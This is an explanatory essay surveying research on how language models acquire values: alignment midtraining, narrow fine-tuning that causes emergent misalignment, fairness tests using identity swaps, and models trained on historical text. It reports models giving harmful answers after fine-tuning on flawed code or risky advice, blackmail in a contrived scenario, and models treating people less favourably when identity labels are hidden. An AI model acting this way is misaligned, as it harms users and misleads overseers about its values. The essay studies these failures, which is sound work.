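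Four tests differed from the training material. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait, adapting its approach each time. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved behaviour on all four tests. Midtraining on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations. This came only after weeks in which midtraining failed or damaged the model's abilities.

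During those weeks, the models learned to recite the traits before they learned to act on them. When asked to name important principles for an AI system, an early version would list the right ones, but it didn't reliably follow them in conversation. This is a very basic form of the gap between capability and disposition that worried Carlsmith.

The conversations taught surface features along with the traits. In one early attempt, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they filled the data with examples of this. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked what 1 + 1 was. Each example was sensible, but every request in the data was unclear, so "always ask" fitted the examples as well as "ask when the request is unclear", and the model learned the simpler rule.

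The remedy for such a case is to include clear requests that the assistant simply answers. To find less obvious patterns, the team had a language model scan batches of conversations for recurring features and count how often each occurred. It found that many answers began by acknowledging the user's feelings, and many began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The team removed the conversations with either pattern and trained again. The share of answers that began by acknowledging feelings fell from 26% to 20%, and the share that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing fell from 52% to 41%.

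Neither change affected how often the model endorsed delusions, although the team had suspected that sympathetic openings contributed to the problem. A model can therefore pick up a surface feature that a test of its values doesn't detect. The modest reductions also show that a model can keep a pattern even after it is removed from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports the same problem with more worrying behaviour, including blackmail in a contrived scenario. Deleting the examples that display such behaviour often does surprisingly little to prevent it.

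### Documents that left little trace

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and gave the third neither set. All three then received training on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results.

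On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model with the good examples chose the better action most often and the model with the bad examples least often, as expected. The gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues, who created the documents, found with their own models (roughly 75% versus 60%).

The order disappeared on less similar tests. The two document-trained models behaved about equally well in five of seven conversation tests. The model trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad examples behaved better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made AI misconduct more salient, however the stories ended. The models' average scores did not differ significantly when they worked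 as agents.

OpenAI's results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the training documents were different. OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which an AI system chooses well or badly, such as a monitoring program that must decide whether to report a flaw in another system's code. The scenarios included the character's reasons but did not explain a spec for the model itself. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (short pieces of text) and Li and colleagues used 41 million.

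The difference in later training is at least as important. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that displayed the intended behaviour, and they too found that the documents had much less effect on their own. In the toy calculation, documents without cheese choices leave the intended value at only 30%. On this reading, the two results are compatible, and OpenAI's is closest to a test of the first stage alone.

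It is still unclear whether a value instilled early survives later training for something else. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion to a small model's training, suggests that such material may have a stronger effect because the model learns it last. If so, long training on mathematics afterwards would weaken that advantage. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may add little to a large amount of reasoning training. However, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from general training on text and from fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models, and developers' methods may differ enough for both results to hold.

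### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In the clarification example, the model extended a habit too far. In a more alarming case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society that were unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later experiments produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A very small change to a model's parameters can be enough to cause it.

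*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, compared with 0% before. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Here, too, the data fit more than one rule, since every training example is consistent with both "give risky financial advice" and "be an assistant that doesn't care what happens to its users". The models often behaved as if they had learned something like the second, broader rule, unlike the models in the Deep Value Benchmark, which mostly went by the more superficial regularity. This counts against a general claim that language models learn only surface features. It also gives little reason to expect that models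 will extend values well, because the developers chose the financial examples and not the disposition that came with them.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers could predict how badly a model would answer a question after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question beforehand. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Both findings suggest that the spread depends on connections the model had already learned, probably because people who give reckless advice in one kind of text tend to behave badly in others.

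It is unclear whether developers can teach a model the narrow lesson without the broad one. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one of their narrow datasets and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well while behaving better elsewhere. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions that Soligo and colleagues have looked for ways to fine-tune narrowly by adding a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved. A narrow solution may exist that ordinary training doesn't favour, as may have been true of the honesty rule.

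Emergent misalignment also does not erase what a model has learned about values. The researchers who fine-tuned the Llama model took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original version and added it to the misaligned one. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and the honesty score rose to at least 74.6%, well above where it had started. The misaligned model had evidently kept a usable representation of honesty. This fits Soares's claim that a system may understand what people want and still do something else, though here the cause was a mistaken choice of training examples, not a great increase in capability.

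### Predicting the side effects

If training on one value changes others, developers would like to know which ones before they begin. Even training meant to improve a model can have harmful side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more inclined to flatter. It also cites one by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which training on a few positive traits improved behaviour across many tests.

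Liu and colleagues measured these side effects in 392 trained models. They took 66 values, such as not telling white lies, from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four openly available models on 49 of these values, one value at a time and by two methods. They tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, and had a language model rate how closely each response followed the value in question.

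The effect of training on one value is the change in how well the model follows another, as a share of the largest change possible. If *a* is the score before training and *a*′ the score after it, the effect is:

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) when the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* when it falls

Suppose a model respects users' own decisions in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it not to tell white lies raises the rate to 80%, the effect is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the training instead lowers the rate to 45%, the effect is −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

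The researchers then tried to predict these effects from information available before training. One method compared written descriptions of the values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would rise and fall together. Another compared the model's internal activity. For each value, it took the model's average activity on responses that supported the value and subtracted the average on responses that opposed it. This gave a direction for each value, and the similarity between two directions was the prediction.

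Predictions from descriptions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the prediction puts all the pairs in the right order. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects aren't. For example, training on honesty may change kindness more than training on kindness changes honesty.

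A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the order of the effects, so a developer couldn't rely on it to rule out a harmful side effect. The clearer finding is that the descriptions failed to predict the effects. Two values that sound alike may have little to do with each other in a trained model, and a spec that seems coherent may combine values that conflict. What a model learns from examples of warmth depends on how warm responses differ from cold ones in its data and its earlier training. In real conversations, for example, warm people may also agree more.

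Liu and colleagues tested one practical use of the method. They trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message in which the model seemed to have already acted against one of them, to see whether it would return to its values or carry on. Models trained on sets whose values had similar internal directions were more likely to return, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions was not significantly related to how likely the models were to return. The researchers drew the values in each set at random and used one small model, so the result is an early indication of how a developer might choose values that support each other.

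If there is a common pattern of values for networks to find, separately trained models should represent values in similar ways. In the same study, Liu and colleagues compared the similarities among all 66 values across their models and training methods and found an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these comparisons involve two versions of the same base model, but the correlation was 0.90 between two small models from different families, Olmo and Qwen, trained by the same method.

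The agreement is good evidence that the models didn't each learn an arbitrary scheme that happened to fit their data. It is weaker evidence about values themselves, because the developers of both families draw heavily on web text, which could give the models the same associations whether or not those associations are sound.

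## Whether a model can judge apart from the outlook of its training text

If two models learned an association from the same kind of text, their agreement can't show whether either has moved beyond the outlook of that text. Researchers can test this more directly by changing who is involved in a case and seeing whether a model's verdict changes, or by training a model only on old text and seeing whether it ever objects to something its sources accepted.

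### Two kinds of flip

Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of cases that differ only in someone's identity. In one pair, a landlord wants to evict a tenant who is a month behind with the rent, and the tenant is Polish in one version and Nigerian in the other. They write another 100 pairs that differ in a relevant fact, such as whether the tenant has lost his job or has the money and refuses to pay. They then count how often each model's verdict flips within a pair.

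| Model | Flips when only identity changes | Flips when a relevant fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 4 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Rigid | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Partial or unstable | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A test of impartiality has to check whether a model can tell when something relevant differs, as well as count identity flips. Counting only the flips would rate the discerning and rigid models as equally impartial, and a model that condemned every eviction would score better than both because it would never flip. The rigid model treats Polish and Nigerian tenants alike, but it also treats a tenant who can't pay like one who won't.

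The discerning model flipped 70 verdicts, but the other 30 are not necessarily mistakes, because a relevant fact can count for or against an eviction without reversing the verdict. The flips also have to go in the right direction. A model that sided with the landlord only when the tenant had lost his job would score well on the number of flips but judge badly.

A model's verdict may also change by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models rank emergency patients by urgency, runs 500 cases twice with identical wording and settings to measure this. If a model changes its verdict in 3 of 100 identical repeats, 4 changes in 100 after the patient's identity is altered are almost no evidence of prejudice. *EQUITRIAGE* also varies sex and name separately. One version makes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" male but keeps the name, and another changes Keisha to Aaliyah, leaving sex and race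 the same. If the ranking changes as often for Aaliyah as for a male Keisha, the model is probably reacting to small changes in wording.

In a paper in *Nature*, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities recommended testing models by varying both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of a case. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the team was concerned that a model can give acceptable moral answers without basing them on the considerations that matter. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and a competent model should take that into account while ignoring whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The team also wants new, deliberately awkward cases, since most of the existing test questions, and people's commentary on them, are already in the models' training text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large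 Language Models* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty that an answer repeating a pattern from the training text can look the same as one the model reasoned its way to.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. All eight models listed a different number of features when distracted, but the content of the lists stayed similar. This is good evidence that distractions don't easily change which features models identify. However, the study measured only stability, and a model that rigidly answered every case with "harm, fairness and honesty" would also be stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models pick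 out the right features when a case is clear, so the strength of their result depends on those comparisons.

### When the label disappears

*Belief-Sim* (2026) points out that low flip rates under identity swaps don't guarantee fairness, because a model may respond to identity indirectly. It might treat the words "Polish" and "Nigerian" alike but react to a name, an accent or a neighbourhood. Models may also have learned during safety training to be careful when a prompt mentions someone's race.

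Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this with three versions of 100 everyday dilemmas. The first gave no identities. The second stated them openly, for example that person A was an Asian man and person B a Hispanic man. The third replaced those statements with clues, such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", from which a model could work out the same identities. Nothing else about the dilemmas changed, so a model that ignored identity should have decided the same way in every version.

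The researchers used each model's decision without identities as the baseline and counted changes in both directions. The "against" rate is the share of decisions that favoured the person at baseline but went against them once the model had their identity. The "in-favour" rate is the share that changed the other way. Hiding the label raised the against rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but the in-favour rate by only 0.9. Nearly every model solved more than 93% of the hardest puzzles, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles solved correctly, so misreading the puzzles doesn't explain it. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that many models are fair mainly when a prompt looks like a fairness test.

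The figures better support a weaker claim. With open labels, models on average treated women 2.8 points and non-binary people 3.1 points more favourably than their baseline, and treated men about the same as the baseline. With hidden labels, the average was negative for all three. White people were also treated less favourably. A shift against everyone isn't prejudice against a particular group, and some of it could come from solving a long puzzle before making the decision. Shafiei and colleagues reply that a general disturbance would raise the for and against rates equally, but a puzzle might make models both less stable and a little harsher, which would mainly raise the against rate. Giving models an equally hard puzzle about hat colours would show how much of the shift comes from the puzzle.

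The differences between groups are better evidence of partiality. Hispanic people lost the most, and White and Muslim people lost the least. Small open models such as Ministral 8B tended to shift most against the person, while GPT-4o became more favourable when the labels were hidden.

A small net figure can also hide many reversals. When Grok 4.1 had to work out from a puzzle that the person was a man, it reversed 31.5% of the decisions that had gone against him and 35.2% of those that had favoured him, a net figure of −3.7 points. GPT-OSS-20B had a net figure of +2.4 points, but it reversed only 3.8% and 1.4% of its decisions. Grok's decisions were far less stable, even though neither model showed much overall tendency to favour or disfavour men.

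### Who decides what is relevant

Counting the second kind of flip requires a list of facts that ought to matter, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied three changes known to influence people. Each of their 302 dilemmas sets a moral rule against some benefit. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Some versions spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Others describe the suffering vividly or make the people at risk the decision-maker's family instead of strangers.

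Sauter and Schirmer asked 22 models whether to keep or break the rule, repeating each version 60 times to average out the effects of question format and answer order. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it after each change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A shift of that size often leaves a model's usual choice the same, as when it goes from breaking the rule in 20% of attempts to 30%, but it changes the usual choice of a model that goes from 45% to 55%.

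Models that kept to the rules more firmly at first shifted about as much as the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that stays firm on standard dilemmas will also stay firm when given a moving description.

Whether these shifts count as discernment depends on one's moral theory. A strict impartialist would say that a hostage's life matters equally whoever the hostage is, so a flip for the sake of one's family belongs with the identity flips. Most people think family ties create special duties, so they would count the same flip as discernment. The vivid descriptions are also hard to interpret. They kept the outcome constant, so a model that changed its verdict may have responded to the prose, or it may have grasped for the first time how bad the suffering was. Even the versions that spelled out the benefit mostly made explicit what the dilemma already implied. The study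 clearly shows that context changes models' verdicts, but not how well those verdicts track new relevant facts.

People's judgements shifted too, but by different amounts. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, putting family at risk moved them most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not reliably predict similar shifts when the context changed. GPT-4o mini fell into the same category as people (keeping the rule, breaking it or undecided) on 65% of the originals. OpenHermes, an older and smaller model, did so on only 35%, about what guessing among three categories would give. Yet its shifts matched people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did when the change concerned benefits or suffering. The comparison is rough because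 it covers only 20 dilemmas.

Sauter and Schirmer could also make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal adviser might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. A developer who made that adjustment would decide how much a family tie or a scream should count, and the model would apply that decision.

### Neuman's conditions

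Neuman suggested that a model might reach impartiality by combining many people's viewpoints, and proposes conditions for testing whether it does. The conditions are easiest to follow with the earlier choice between policy A, which gives nine people 10 and one person 1, and policy B, which gives all ten people 6.

The researchers first ask a model to choose without giving it any identity, then tell it that it is one of the nine, or that it is the tenth. A model that picks A in one role and B in the other is following its assigned interest, whereas one that protects the worst off picks B in both. The prompt should ask what would be fair rather than what the model would like, because a model told to be a wealthy landlord may take the instruction as a request to play a part and answer as a landlord would.

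In the veil condition, the model is told that it will be one of the ten but not which one. In another, it is told that it has an equal chance of being each of them. Comparing its choices tests whether it responds to this information or just to the mention of fairness. Harsanyi's reasoning favours A when the chances are equal, while Rawls's case for protecting the worst off relied partly on people not knowing the odds. A model that chose B behind the veil and A with equal chances would be following the arguments closely. If it chose B every time, it might be firmly committed to protecting the worst off, or it might simply have learned that equal shares sound fair.

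Neuman's remaining conditions change the groups. Real labels such as "Christian" or "rich" may prompt the model to repeat a familiar political argument, so researchers could use invented groups instead, such as Orins, Belans and Taves, and give each a size, income, state of health and set of opportunities. If the model's choice changes when real names replace the invented ones, it is responding to what it associates with those names. In the last condition, a historically dominant group is the poorest and a historically excluded one controls most of the wealth. A model that follows Rawls should protect whichever group is worst off.

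However, a real group's name also brings its history into the comparison. If past exclusion still limits the group's opportunities, a model that gives it extra consideration may be responding to a relevant fact, and the invented groups would need the same history for the comparison to be fair. Reversing the groups' status has a similar problem, because someone who believes that past wrongs should be repaired could favour the historically excluded group even after it became rich, without being confused about who is poor.

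Neuman also wants researchers to compare models before and after fine-tuning, because a preference for the worst off that appears only afterwards probably comes from the developers. His draft describes this programme but reports no results, although its abstract refers to data on people, base models and fine-tuned models. He cites a 2023 study by Simmons in which models told to be liberal or conservative justified their moral views in the style of the assigned group. Assigned identities evidently affect how models argue, but experiments with the veil itself seem to be scarce.

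The closest available evidence comes from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), in which models divided resources without a veil. The paper compared the results with several standards of fairness, including Rawls's and envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. The models' divisions did not match people's preferences, and the models failed to use money to even things out. If two people want the same bicycle, for instance, a fair division might give it to one and cash to the other. Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions instead of proposing one. A veil experiment that offered only policies A and B might therefore be weak evidence of the policies a model would propose itself.

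### Models without the later view

An identity swap can show that a model applies a standard evenly, but that standard could still be the one found in its training text. This is easier to examine in a model trained only on old text, because people can compare its verdicts with an outlook that many have since abandoned.

Instructing a current model to answer as if it were 1914 is not enough to make it write convincingly in the style of the period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914. A second model, trained to date prose, gave the continuations a wide spread of dates that peaked in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 examples of the period's style. A smaller version fine-tuned on period text produced continuations that passed as genuine with the dating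 model, but experts could often tell the difference. When shown four passages and asked to find the genuine one, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. They would have chosen the two equally often if the imitation were perfect.

This affects how to interpret the historical models in the 2024 project ProgressGym. ProgressGym made each one by further training Llama 3, a modern model, on text from a single century. An enlightened remark from the fourteenth-century model could therefore come from fourteenth-century text or from the modern web text in Llama 3's original training.

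Newer projects train models on old text. Ranke-4B, a family of models from Zurich, includes versions trained on text ending at different dates between 1913 and 1946. Its makers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, claim in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, though their essay gives no figures. Talkie is larger than Ranke-4B, and Luo and colleagues took more care to keep later influences out of TypewriterLM, their 1913 model.

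Modern influences can enter a model through fine-tuning as well as through misdated documents. Luo and colleagues note that talkie could name the American president of 1936, and Claude's ratings shaped how it converses. For TypewriterLM, they limited the answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage and common function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote many of the questions for the smaller of two training sets and helped to select the examples in both. The limit on wording is therefore better at keeping out modern vocabulary than modern taste. If TypewriterLM objected to a practice of its time, modern influence would be a less likely explanation than if talkie made the same objection, but it would still be possible.

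### What observers have seen so far

Most reports describe models repeating their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces period views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. When given the phrase about "the Jewish question", the larger of the two Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* adopted the tone of a population study. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, gave a figure of 82,000 for the whole province. A model that misses such a large contradiction will probably also miss one between a prejudice and a principle.

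This weakness makes it hard to tell why a model fails to criticise something. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, talkie's base version scores 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for a small modern model. Some of that gap reflects unfamiliar science and language, but talkie and TypewriterLM also seem to reason less well. A more capable model trained on the same sources might object to things that talkie accepts.

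The most suggestive observation comes from people's conversations with talkie. Yakura and colleagues report that participants asked whether women were men's equals and whether all races were equal, then pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract while judging against particular groups. One researcher read all the conversations and grouped them by topic, but did not formally count such cases. If the description is accurate, talkie learned both a general principle and exceptions to it from its sources. A person who reflected on this conflict might give up the exceptions, but here the participants seem to have noticed it rather than talkie.

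Researchers could turn this observation into an identity-swap test that relies little on modern opinion. One of the study's prompts is an unfinished sentence about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They could give talkie the same sentence about a married man whose wife has an income. If talkie gave a favourable completion for the man but not the woman, they could show it both completions along with its own statement about equality and ask it to reconsider. A writer of the time might have replied that sex is relevant because men and women have different duties. If talkie gave that reply, the researchers would have to ask for a reason that didn't assume the conclusion, and someone would have to judge whether it provided one.

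### If an old model criticised its own age

Suppose a model trained on text from before 1931 output the judgement that a married woman has as much right to a job as her husband. That judgement would go against what most Americans told Gallup a few years later, but the model might be repeating arguments that were already in print. Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Women and Economics*, published in 1898, made a book-length case for women's financial independence, and other writers made similar arguments.

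How often a model defends married women's work is more informative than whether it ever does. If 10% of the relevant passages in its training text defended such work, a model that merely reproduced its sources in proportion would do so in about one answer in ten. A single such answer would therefore not be evidence of independent judgement, but 60 out of 100 would need another explanation. The model may defend the minority view more often because the reasons for it are more consistent with the rest of what the model learned. The wording of the question could also be responsible, since a question phrased like a suffragist's pamphlet is likely to get an answer that agrees with it.

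A collection of old text may also contain much less dissent than existed at the time. Harvard's library books supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text. Separately collected pamphlets, a common form for unpopular opinions, amount to about 80,000 tokens out of 54 billion. Some dissenters published books that libraries kept, so the pamphlet share understates how much dissent the collection contains. Researchers would still have to measure the dissent in a model's training text, because they can't infer it from a general history of the period.

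A controlled test would train two models on the same text, except that one copy would omit every argument against a particular practice. Researchers would then ask both models about the practice many times in neutral wording. If the model trained without those arguments still objected, and gave reasons that followed from principles left in its training text, that would be strong evidence that it can judge apart from the text's outlook. It would also count against the strict form of the view that a model's judgements are limited by its training data. No published experiment appears to have done this.

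Removing the dissent from the training text is the hard part. Yakura and colleagues discuss a similar project, in which two copies of a 1930 model would be trained on text about the years up to 1950, one of them on a record without the Second World War. They point out that researchers would have to construct this record, because nearly all the text of the period mentions the war. Arguments about women's work are less pervasive, but opponents often quoted them to refute them, and novels raised the issue without arguing either way. Deleting all of this could also delete the information a model needs to judge marriage and work.

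Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a departure from the period's outlook. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages were plausible for 1914, they found the task difficult and agreed 79.4% of the time, only moderately better than chance. They struggled, for example, with how ethnocentric a passage had to be to suit the period. Scholars could misread an ordinary opinion of 1914 as criticism of the age because they expected something worse.

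### Later opinion as an answer key

People who test a model trained on old text are likely to mark its criticism correct if later generations came to agree. This is reasonable for practices such as slavery, where the later view rests on reasons that the earlier one never answered. It is unreliable as a general standard because opinion doesn't always improve with time. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials considered mentally unfit, and many educated people approved. A model trained on text up to 1900 that endorsed compulsory sterilisation would have scored well against the consensus of the 1920s despite being wrong.

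In ProgressGym's prediction tasks, a method succeeds if it predicts how values changed next, whether or not they improved. This is useful for keeping a model up to date, but it makes each century's values the standard for judging those of the century before.

Testers also tend to choose practices that people now condemn, so a model that objects to everything can seem insightful. It would condemn all of 100 rejected practices, and testers would catch the problem only if they also asked about another 100 that have stood up to later criticism, such as keeping promises to the dying or feeding prisoners. As in the identity test, testers need to count both how often the model objects when there is good reason to and how often it objects when there isn't.

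Modern judges may also take their own values for granted. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty, on a scale of 1 to 7. Their average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after talking with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 after talking with GPT-5.5. Yet talkie led them to reconsider their own values barely more than GPT-5.5 did. One participant wondered which of today's beliefs would shock future generations. Some who talked with GPT-5.5 thought it had a liberal bias. If they are right, an answer key based on current opinion would reward an old model for acquiring the outlook of current models.

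Later opinion offers an answer about the transplant patient. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that a person whose brain has permanently stopped functioning should count as dead, and many legal systems have adopted some version of that rule. By this standard, talkie would be right if it judged that the surgeons may take his heart. But one of the committee's stated reasons was that the old definition was causing controversy over obtaining organs. The rule may therefore be widely accepted partly because it helps people who need a heart, and someone who doubts that the patient is dead will want a reason that doesn't depend on who benefits.
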